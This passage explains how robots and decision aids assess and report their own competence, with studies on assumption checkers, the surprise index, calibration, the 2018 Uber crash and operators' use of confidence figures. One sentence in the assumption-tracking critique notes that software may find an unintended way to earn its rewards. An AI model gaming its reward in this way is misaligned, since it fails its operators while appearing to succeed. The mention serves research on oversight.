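In the navigation task, runs with more violations per second took longer. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four layouts, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Halfway through the allowed time, the predictions in all three studies separated successful runs from failures well.

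The navigation robot and the arm reached that point sooner than the maze robot. Their overhead cameras show the whole scene, so the checkers can detect problems before they affect the task. The maze robot senses only its immediate surroundings and has to move before it can detect errors in its map. Predictions that used alignment checkers were also better early in a run than those that used only progress checkers, which need time to accumulate evidence.

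These tests mostly involved familiar kinds of trouble. The navigation robot, for example, met new layouts, but its camera and wheel faults were of the same kinds as in training. The results don't show how the method copes with a kind of fault that nobody anticipated.

### When conditions change midway

Six further runs are more informative on this point, although each is a single trial. In one, the navigation robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, and in another it started noisy and then recovered. The alignment checkers responded almost immediately in both cases. A forecast that used only progress checkers took much longer to change because it still included the robot's earlier speed.

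In the third run, damage to the wheels after 60 seconds made the robot drive in circles when it tried to go straight. The alignment checkers detected the violations, but the robot continued to predict success for a long time. The damage was more severe than anything in the training data, so even in the most similar past moments, the robot could still reach its charger.

In the maze, the researchers added walls after step 15. The map checker found the difference at step 16, and the forecast that used only alignment checkers fell. That forecast recovered two steps later because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about step 29, the robot kept hitting a wall. No alignment checker covered the assumption that this would not happen, and the alignment-only forecast did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions caught the problem sooner. The forecast that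 combined both kinds of checker did best.

The robot arm had two such runs. In one, the researchers changed the camera's hue and brightness after 54 seconds, and every forecast fell quickly. The training data had included similar changes. In the other, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it, and stopped after 60 seconds. The checker for a stationary scene malfunctioned, so the forecast that used only alignment checkers kept predicting success. The progress checkers had revealed the trouble by about 30 to 40 seconds. The paper counts the optimistic forecast as a mistake because the arm would have failed if the interference had continued. The forecast would be correct if judged only by the outcome, since the interference stopped and the arm finished in time.

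### Separating successes from failures is not calibration

The 2023 study measured whether successful runs got higher forecasts than failures, but not whether the forecasts were calibrated. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, which was 9.2 percentage points for the navigation robot and 24.4 for the robot arm. An operator who read the arm's forecasts as probabilities could have badly misjudged its chance of success.

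The proposed remedy is a second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. Its inputs are how closely the present moment resembles past ones, how certain the first prediction was, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. The resemblance measure addresses the problem in the wheel-damage run, where even the nearest past cases were poor matches. With the second model, the average gap fell to 0.7 points for the navigation robot and 2.6 for the arm.

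Platt calibration, a simpler standard method that rescales the original forecasts, achieves much of that gain. It too reduced the navigation robot's gap to 0.7 points. However, rescaling cannot improve the ranking of good and bad prospects, and the second model can help more with that. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the arm's original forecasts scored 0.774 at separating successes from failures. The second model scored 0.948, but at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. An operator would also need to know that the new figure is confidence in the prediction, so 90% confidence in a prediction of failure means a 10% chance of success.

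### The surprise index

Even without a list of assumptions, a machine can look for evidence that its model is wrong. One measure is the surprise index, which Habbema proposed in 1976 in work on medical diagnosis. It is the total probability, under the model, of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Despite its name, a lower index means a more surprising observation.

Suppose the truck's model gives the motorcycle gang a 60% chance of going north, 25% of going east, 10% of going south and 5% of staying put. If the gang goes south, only staying put was less likely, so the index is 0.05. If it goes east, the index is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

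The calculation is easy for four possible moves but soon becomes impractical for a series of observations. Twenty readings from a sensor that reports only "gang" or "no gang" can occur in more than a million combinations, and the software would need the probability of each. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact shortcut for measurements that jointly follow a bell curve. If *y* is the list of measurements, μ the list of predicted values and Σ the matrix that describes their predicted spread and correlations, then:

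ε = (*y* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*y* − μ)

surprise index = 1 − *F*(ε)

Here *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. If the model predicts that the truck will be 100 metres along a road, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the truck is actually at 110 metres, then ε = (10/5)² = 4 and the index is about 0.046.

Ratheesh and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated spacecraft whose learned control software had to hold an orbit. They point out that the spacecraft's measured path can reveal a thruster that misfires during the flight, while good rewards in training may not.

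The index is closely related to the *p*-value, which statisticians use to judge whether data fit a hypothesis, and it has a similar limitation. It can show that the observations fit the model badly, but not why. A low value could come from a broken sensor, a wrong map or an event that was correctly modeled as rare.

### Reassessing only after a surprise

Repeating a full self-assessment every second would keep the forecast current, but it takes a lot of computing. Conlon and colleagues use the surprise index to decide when a new assessment is worth the cost:

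1. Before the task, the robot simulates it many times, stores the predicted range of states for each time step, and reports an outcome score.
2. At each step, it computes a surprise index for every variable that the designer has chosen to monitor, and takes the lowest.
3. If the lowest index is under a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.
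4. Otherwise, the old score stands.

Event-triggered reassessment was tested on a simulated robot delivering cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and patches of dust. The robot chose the destination with the best score, and each method had 100 attempts in each environment. When the obstacles stayed put, a single assessment at the start worked as well as event-triggered reassessment, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, event-triggered reassessment led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In another test, the robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared and fell when they appeared, so the method can also show an operator that a task has become easier.

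*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* reports tests with a wheeled robot that had to cross a simulated area within 60 seconds of driving. Over 20 runs in each condition, the average index was 0.88 when the robot's model was accurate, 0.16 when rough ground unexpectedly slowed it, and 0.08 when a wall unexpectedly blocked its path. Computing the index took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took about 46 seconds.

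The study compared seven thresholds. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which took more time but kept the score closer to what continual reassessment would have given. Both scores came from the same simulator, so the comparison can't show whether the score was calibrated, only whether it was up to date. The 60-second limit did not include time spent on assessment.

A threshold also determines how often the robot reassesses unnecessarily. If the model is correct, a single continuous measurement gives an index below 0.05 in 5% of checks. With three independent measurements, the lowest index falls below 0.05 in about 14% of checks, or eight or nine times a minute at one check per second. The robot in this study would probably have had fewer false alarms, because its model seems to have predicted too wide a range of positions. With correct predictions, the lowest index would average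 at most 0.5, but the study found an average of 0.88. With such wide predictions, the robot may miss small but real deviations.

The accuracy of a reassessment also depends on the updated model. In the study's comparison of thresholds, the robot had a sensor that could identify both the rough ground and the wall, and it added them to its model before simulating again. If a robot slows down without identifying the cause, its new simulation will start from the right place but may repeat the original mistake about the ground ahead.

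### Combining several monitors

Some safety-critical machines come with a mathematical proof that they will behave safely as long as certain assumptions hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating, while the machine is running, how likely it is that the proof still applies. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its sonar software measures distances to within a known margin of error. A strong current could make the vehicle respond differently from the model, and murky water could push the sonar software's errors beyond that margin.

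A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds. A logical formula then selects the assumptions that matter at the moment. Three of them always matter: the vehicle started from a state that the proof covers, it moves as modelled, and it locates the pipeline accurately. The others depend on the obstacle detector:

- If the detector reports no obstacle, the proof also requires that it has not missed one.
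- If the detector reports an obstacle, the proof also requires that the obstacle is real and that the measured distance to it is accurate.

Ruchkin and colleagues explain the logic this way, but their printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false obstacles. A monitor built from that formula would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle exactly when the detector reports a clear path.

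One cause may break several assumptions, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Murky water, for example, can make the detector both miss obstacles and misjudge distances. Suppose five assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is about 77% if they are independent, 95% if they always fail together, and 75% if no two ever fail at the same time. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to estimate these dependencies from training data and simulations, but theirs is a position paper and does not test the approach.

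The combined figure is meant as a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe, because the proof guarantees safety if every relevant assumption holds, and the vehicle may still be safe if one fails. A reading of 75% would therefore mean that the mission is at least 75% likely to be safe, provided that the monitors are calibrated and the list of assumptions is complete.

### Can designers list enough assumptions?

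Israelsen and colleagues doubt that such a list can be complete. They write that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated machine can be "staggeringly large", and that checking them could take more computing than the original task. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. The group's five-factor framework scores the planning process instead of individual assumptions.

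In their tracking studies, Cao and colleagues left out checkers for the position of one robot's camera and the calibration of another's. They had no alignment checker for repeated collisions in the maze, and their checker for a stationary scene failed. The navigation robot's decision-making software had about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment software had more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that identifying every assumption may be infeasible, especially for designers who assemble a robot from other people's software.

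But an incomplete list can still be useful. In tests of different subsets of the navigation robot's checkers, every subset did a good job of separating successes from failures once 10% of the mission was complete. Using only the sensor checkers was a good compromise between effort and accuracy. Subsets can work partly because a single fault often sets off several checkers. Camera noise, for example, made the robot's wheels appear to misbehave. These results are encouraging for camera and wheel faults, the only kinds tested, but they provide little evidence about faults that affect none of the chosen checkers.

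The factor framework leaves assumptions unlisted, but it has the same problem. Israelsen and colleagues argue that their analysis reveals the combined consequences of all the assumptions in the machine's design. This can work once there are real results to compare with the predictions. But before departure, the predictions come from a simulation that contains the same assumptions, including any mistakes in the map. The surprise index also requires foresight, because a designer must choose which variables to monitor.

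### Does a broken assumption mean failure?

Israelsen and colleagues also object that a violated assumption may change the chance of success without deciding the outcome. The truck could get through by luck despite a faulty sensor. Software may also fail the dispatcher while every listed assumption holds, if it finds an unintended way to earn its rewards. Conlon and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier version of assumption tracking, which they say detects deviations but doesn't predict whether they will affect the task.

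This is a good reason not to treat every violation as a failure, but it is a weaker objection to the 2023 method, which uses past runs to estimate how much a violation matters. In one robot-arm run, for example, a slight change in the light set off the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table. The forecast still indicated success because the training data included similar cases, and the arm finished in just under a minute. But, as in the wheel-damage run, the robot can judge the effect of a violation only if it has experienced something similar, and collecting that experience may mean letting robots fail.

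Cao and colleagues argue that confidence metrics like those in the factor framework resemble their progress checkers and lack direct checks of assumptions. Their results show that direct checks can reveal problems before they slow the robot down. But the progress checkers in those tests measured speed, distance, completed moves and the like, which are much simpler than an outcome score from hundreds of simulated runs. Cao and colleagues did not run the factor framework on their robots, so the tests don't show which approach forecasts better. They suggest using confidence scores as additional progress checkers, which would combine the two approaches in one system.

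### Assumptions used and assumptions shown

The last objection from Israelsen and colleagues is that supervisors don't usually examine the assumptions behind a task before delegating it, but predict the other party's behaviour from what they think it knows, wants and can do. Israelsen and colleagues cite airline pilots, who can be surprised by how an aircraft's automation responds to a command.

Even if this describes supervisors accurately, it bears on how many assumptions to show on the screen, not on whether the software should check them. The truck could run forty checks every second and use them to adjust its forecast, and the dispatcher would see only the resulting figure. The argument also describes only what supervisors usually do, which doesn't establish that they would ignore a short, relevant warning.

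An assumption can be worth showing even if the machine cannot check it. The truck's sensors cannot detect whether a bridge 40 km ahead is open, but if the screen shows that the route depends on it, a dispatcher who has just heard on the radio about a flood can cancel the trip.

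## Why can a confidence figure mislead when it rests on part of the information?

A confidence figure is the probability of success given the information and model that the machine used. An operator who knows something more may need a different number. This is true even when the machine is well calibrated, because calibration is measured as an average over all the occasions on which the machine reports the same figure.

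Suppose the delivery truck has a 90% chance of success if a bridge on its route is open and a 10% chance if the bridge is closed. Its software takes for granted that the bridge is open and reports 90%. If the bridge is open on 99 nights out of 100, about 89% of those runs succeed, so the truck's record looks well calibrated. Tonight the dispatcher hears about a flood on the radio and gives the bridge a 60% chance of being open. The chance of a delivery is then:

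0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

The difference matters most when the penalty for failure is large. Under the earlier scoring rule with a 10-point loss for a failed run, sending the truck is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 89%, so the dispatcher should send it at 90% and keep it at home at 58%.

To make this correction, the dispatcher has to know that the 90% assumes the bridge is open, and what the truck's chance would be if it were closed. If a detour gave the truck a 70% chance with the bridge closed, the answer would be 82% instead of 58%. The dispatcher must also know whether the software has already allowed for a closure. If the software gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open, it will report 74%. The right answer for the dispatcher is still 58%, but a dispatcher who mistakes the 74% for an open-bridge figure and adjusts it the same way will get 48%.

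### A design assumption in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's outputs second by second.

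The software used an object's classification and recent movements to predict where the object would go. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movements of an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed.

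| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
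| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that time. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The software reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips gives a success rate of 99.998%, but that average is almost no guide to the chance of a safe trip when someone is crossing the road between crosswalks with a bicycle. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered it, so people in the company had relevant information that the software's design left out.

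It isn't clear that a better confidence report would have prevented the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact, and that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor. A program that checks whether classifications stay stable, like the checkers Cao and colleagues wrote for their robots, could have detected the repeated changes in classification before then. But it would probably also have flagged many harmless objects, and an operator looking at a phone may miss a warning on a screen. Uber later changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's past positions.

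### A poor score with two possible causes

Sometimes the missing information is about the machine itself. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on the easiest of their three road networks, where it has several escape routes. Its plan came from a solver that had not converged, meaning that it stopped before its calculations had settled. Every simulated run ended with a negative total, so the outcome assessment, which compares likely gains and losses with the competency standard, was −1.

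The score of −1 was a correct forecast of what would happen under that plan. But the truck also scored −1 on the hardest network, where even the best possible plan could not avoid the motorcycle gang. A dispatcher who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart. On the hardest network, the dispatcher should cancel the run or wait for the gang to move, but on the easy one, the solver needs more time to find a better plan.

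The software computes the outcome score by simulating the solver's plan, so a worse plan usually gets a worse score. Solver quality can separate the two cases because it compares that plan with a trusted solver's plan for the same task. A hard road affects both plans, so it need not change the comparison. On the hardest network, the best possible plan scores at least 1 for solver quality, meaning it is no worse than the trusted solver's, even though the truck has no chance of arriving. On the easy network, the unfinished plan would score well below 1 if the trusted solver does well there.

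An operator therefore needs solver quality to interpret a low outcome score, but can interpret solver quality without the outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues recommend showing at least these two together. Their claim that outcome scores can be trusted only when solver quality is good is too strong for their own example, where the simulation correctly predicted that the unfinished plan would fail. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from the score that the road was too hard. A high outcome score can also be reassuring despite low solver quality, because a mediocre plan may be good enough for an easy delivery.

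### Equal scores from unequal risks

A single score can also mislead when the machine has all the relevant information because, as noted earlier, very different prospects can earn the same outcome score. Compare two jobs:

- Job A has a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 3.
- Job B has a 10% chance of gaining 27 points and a 90% chance of losing 1.

With a threshold of 0, gains outweigh losses by three to one in both jobs, so each has an outcome score of 0.5.

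An operator who needs a success tonight should choose job A. One who will repeat the job hundreds of times and cares only about the total should choose job B, which averages 1.8 points per run compared with 0.6 for job A. Even then, there is a 35% chance that the first ten runs of job B will all fail.

Some obvious adjustments don't help. People often give losses more weight than equal gains, but counting losses double lowers both scores to 0.2. Israelsen and colleagues mention that such ambiguities could be resolved with another version of the formula, which squares each gain and loss before averaging. That version separates the two jobs, but it gives job A a score of 0 and job B a score of 0.98. An operator who takes a high score to mean likely success would choose job B, which fails nine times out of ten.

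A plain probability of success would distinguish the jobs, as 90% and 10%. However, it would still be 90% for job A if failure meant losing 300 points instead of 3.

### Evidence counted twice

Operators usually form their own opinion before seeing the machine's figure. Suppose a delivery is as likely to succeed as to fail before anyone looks at the evidence. The dispatcher studies the situation and becomes 80% sure that it will succeed, and the truck also reports 80%. How sure the dispatcher should be now depends on the evidence behind each figure.

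A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If the two 80% figures rest on independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to give 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both rest on the same roadside sensor readings, the second figure adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. With the 10-point penalty for failure, the dispatcher should send the truck in the first case and keep it at home in the second, but the display shows the same two numbers in both cases.

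The combined figure also depends on the starting odds. If 80% of all deliveries succeed, and the dispatcher and the truck each report 80%, then neither has evidence that this delivery is more or less likely to succeed than usual. The combined figure is then still 80%, even if their sources are independent.

Treating shared evidence as independent is known as correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people did this systematically, and analyse mathematically what it does to decisions made with AI. They divide the benefit of showing someone an AI's output into two parts:

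benefit = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is how much better a person would do with the AI's information added to their own than with their own alone, if they combined the two correctly. The penalty is how much they lose by combining them badly.

The truck example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the dispatcher and the truck each get a favourable or unfavourable reading that is right 80% of the time, and failure still loses 10 points. Neither reading alone can justify sending the truck, so each is worth nothing by itself. If the readings are independent, the dispatcher can send the truck when both are favourable, and gains an average of about 0.2 points per night compared with never sending it. If both readings always come from the same sensors, the truck's figure has no marginal value. A dispatcher who multiplies the odds as if the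 readings were independent will send the truck whenever the sensors are favourable, which is on half of all nights, and will lose an average of 0.475 points per night compared with having no figure.

This is an exception to a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Amin and colleagues show that under correlation neglect, an informative AI signal can make decisions strictly worse. What happens as the AI improves depends on the overlap, which they define as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows:

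- With low overlap, people benefit from even a weak AI, although a sufficiently strong one eventually does better alone.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse. A stronger one helps them, and a stronger one still does better alone.
- With high overlap, the combination is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

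These conclusions assume that people keep neglecting the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, even as they gain experience with it. If operators learned which evidence they shared with the machine, the case for handing over the decision would weaken. The analysis is theoretical, but Amin and colleagues cite a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened diagnoses in some circumstances.

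For the same reason, an organisation choosing a decision aid may find the most accurate machine less useful than one that uses evidence the operator lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes ways to measure this extra information across a set of cases and for a single prediction. In its tests, an AI model with more of this information produced larger improvements over people working alone.

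### When a higher figure means a lower chance

Even an operator who knows that the machine's information is different may draw the wrong conclusion from a calibrated figure. Suppose the truck's software reports 80% when the roads are empty and 70% when they are busy. The dispatcher has a police radio, which the software cannot use, and hears whether the gang is out. Heavy traffic slows the truck down, but it also deters the gang, which prefers to work without witnesses. Over 200 nights, the deliveries turn out like this:

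| Truck's report | Gang at home | Gang out | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (empty roads) | 72 of 75 succeed | 8 of 25 succeed | 80 of 100 succeed |
| 70% (busy roads) | 54 of 75 succeed | 16 of 25 succeed | 70 of 100 succeed |

The truck's confidence reports are perfectly calibrated overall, and the dispatcher is right to be more confident when the gang is at home. But on nights when the gang is out, the truck succeeds on only 32% of the runs for which it reports 80% confidence, and on 64% of those for which it reports 70%. If a failed run loses only 1 point, sending the truck is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 37.5%. On those nights, the dispatcher should therefore send the truck when it reports 70% and keep it at home when it reports 80%, a choice few people would make without seeing the table.

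In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who acts at one level of confidence would also act at a higher one. They prove that in infinitely many decision problems, every strategy that follows this rule scores lower than the best one, even when the machine is perfectly calibrated. In the truck example, the best strategy that follows the rule on the 50 nights when the gang is out is to send the truck every time, which scores −2 points in total. The best strategy without that restriction scores 0.75.

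They propose that a machine's figures should be aligned with the operator's confidence as well as calibrated. The figures are perfectly aligned if the actual chance of success never falls when the machine's figure rises, the operator's confidence rises, or both do. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation. If *a* is the machine's figure and *h* is the operator's confidence before seeing it, then:

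maximum alignment error = largest value of *P*(success | *a*, *h*) − *P*(success | *a*′, *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

For the truck, the error is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. When the error is small, some strategy that follows the rule performs almost as well as the best one. A large error doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. With the truck's payoffs, the theorem's upper limit on the loss is 0.76 points per night, but the average loss over the 200 nights is about 0.014.

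One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the machine separately for each level of the operator's confidence. The dispatcher would give an opinion first. The truck would then report 96% or 72% to a confident dispatcher, and 32% or 64% to a worried one. The software would not need the reason for the dispatcher's worry, but its designers would need enough past cases at each level of confidence to calculate the rates.

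### Evidence from art, sarcasm and playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such misalignment in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes with the help of an AI. As the theory assumes, a higher confidence figure from the AI raised people's own confidence more, whatever they had thought beforehand. People with AI help did better than people alone on all four tasks. They did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where the researchers found a single violation of alignment.

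The other tasks fit the theory less well. The income task had a maximum alignment error of 0.298, but people with AI help scored almost the same as the AI (79.9% versus 80.0%) on a measure of how well predictions separate the two possible answers. The painting task had an error of only 0.058, yet people with AI help scored 82.0% and the AI scored 86.7%. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in how well calibrated the AI was, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of alignment. The researchers advised caution and called for an experiment.

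In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) asked participants to guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards and made a guess, then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Of the 703 people recruited, 302 provided data for multicalibration and the rest were split into four groups of about 100.

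Each figure the AI gave applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer. The AI was therefore perfectly calibrated across the game, even though it was slightly wrong about every pile.

For one group, the game biased the visible cards towards the AI's figure. If a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, these participants tended to see too few red ones, so their own evidence repeated the AI's error. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, 0.06 in a group that saw unbiased samples, and 0.10 in a group whose samples were biased away from the AI's figure.

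When their first guess was not the pile's majority colour, participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it. But the tilt changed participants' own evidence as well as its relationship to the AI's figure, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The fourth group provides a cleaner test because its samples had the same tilt as the first group's, but multicalibration had adjusted the AI's figures, reducing the alignment error to 0.12. Participants in the fourth group chose the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

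### Do people allow for what a model lacks?

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used house prices to test whether it is enough to tell operators which information the machine lacks. The "unobservables" of the title are facts that affect the outcome but are not available to the model.

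The 664 participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 81% for a version that used all eight. Participants estimated the prices of 12 houses with feedback and then 12 more without it. One group received no information about the model's gaps. A second group read about them once, at the start, and a third also saw a reminder with every house.

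On average, participants' estimates were closer to the sale price than the model's in all three groups:

| Group | Average improvement over the model |
|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| One prompt at the start | $15,560 |
| Prompt at the start and with every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt produced a significant improvement over no prompt. The single prompt increased errors among people with less experience of browsing for homes. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made these participants aware of a gap without helping them correct for it.

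More experienced participants had tended to use their own judgment, but regular reminders led them to rely more on a combination of the model's price and the missing facts. One experienced participant who had seen only the initial prompt cited the missing information as a reason for ignoring the model altogether. That was probably an overreaction, since a price based on five relevant facts is still a useful starting point.

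A list of missing facts wasn't enough for participants to correct the model's price well. They also needed to know how much each fact would change the price, as the dispatcher does with the bridge. The type of heating predicts prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already carried most of the same information. A participant who made a large adjustment for heating would have counted that information twice. Adding the rating of materials and finish, by contrast, improved accuracy by 6.2 points.

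The prompts may have had little effect because participants didn't need them. With only eight facts to consider and 12 rounds of feedback, people in every group learned to take the bathrooms and the rating into account. A dispatcher has far more to keep track of and gets much less practice with flooded bridges.

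## Do operators decide better when they see a confidence figure?

To test confidence figures, some researchers ask participants how much they trust the machine, some count how often participants follow it, and others count stalls, crashes or correct answers. The first two measures can change without any improvement in decisions. For example, a dispatcher who sends the truck more often on both good and bad nights relies more on the machine but doesn't choose better.

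### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment with 27 pilots in simulated icing. Accurate advice from a decision aid improved their handling of the aircraft. With inaccurate advice, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, particularly when the aid gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

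McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a confidence display could help pilots use a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current diagnosis.

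The pilots who saw updated confidence figures had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest how the display may have prevented stalls. If a pilot follows the advice and feels the aircraft handling worse, a falling confidence figure is a second reason to reverse the response.

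This is good evidence because it concerns what happened to the aircraft, and the participants were experts. However, each group had only 15 pilots, so a simple comparison of averages reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.75 standard deviations. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

### Sending the delivery truck

Israelsen tested the outcome and solver-quality scores on people, using the doughnut truck. Israelsen and Ahmed report that 255 paid online participants each made 40 decisions about whether to send the truck. Different groups saw different reports, with the scores converted to labels on a rating scale. Seeing either score, or both, had a strong positive effect on participants' total delivery score, a weaker effect on reported trust, and a negligible effect on decision time.

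Israelsen and colleagues add that the group with both scores completed the most runs. The total delivery score is better evidence of good judgement than the number of completed runs, which a participant could maximise just by sending the truck every time.

The experiment tested the machine's reports under nearly ideal conditions. Participants based their decisions on the reports, so those without one had little information. The truck also drove in a simulation, where the planner's model can match the roads exactly. The experiment therefore shows that people without specialist training can use these scores, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a score based on an outdated map.

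### Driving a robot past craters

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task at any time. Falling into a crater ended the task, and patches of debris made the robot swerve when it drove itself.

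The participants' map showed only the area near the robot and places it had already explored, but the robot's software simulated the actual layout 100 times before each task. The software then converted the resulting outcome score to one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Each participant did some tasks with a label and some without. For some participants the labels came from the simulations, and for others the software chose them at random.

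Operators began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Under these rules, aborting at the start is better than letting the robot drive if the robot's chance of success is below 40%.

Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based labels than with no label (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also aborted more often, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up on tasks that would have failed. Giving up on those tasks is sensible under this bonus scheme, but a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that more robots reached the goal. Each participant also contributed about eight tasks, which the analysis treated as independent, so the result is less certain than its *p*-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

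Conlon and colleagues also report small increases in trust, but neither was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). The test results imply differences of about 0.13 and 0.05 standard deviations. The robot's driving had a much larger effect, with the same two ratings 1.13 and 1.0 standard deviations higher when the robot followed its plan than when it moved at random half the time.

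The labels had a clearer effect on who drove. Participants took more control when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. But they tended to follow the labels whether or not the labels were accurate. A shift in control therefore shows that people noticed the label, but it improves the outcome only if the label is right.

Conlon and colleagues warn that an assessment made before a task can quickly become outdated if the task is long or complex, and the operator may then push the robot beyond its limits. For example, if each leg of a journey has a 5% chance of invalidating the assessment, then after 14 legs it is more likely than not to be out of date. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment did not have this problem because their display kept updating.

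### Better-placed trust without better answers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions. They gave their own answer first, then chose whether to submit it or a statistical model's answer. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

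Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated, and they varied widely because the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

With the confidence figure, participants chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. They chose it about equally often at every confidence level when the figure was absent. The difference between these patterns was large (*F*(4, 256) = 15.8; partial eta squared, which measures how much variation an effect explains, was about 0.20). It also appeared among participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the model's answer.

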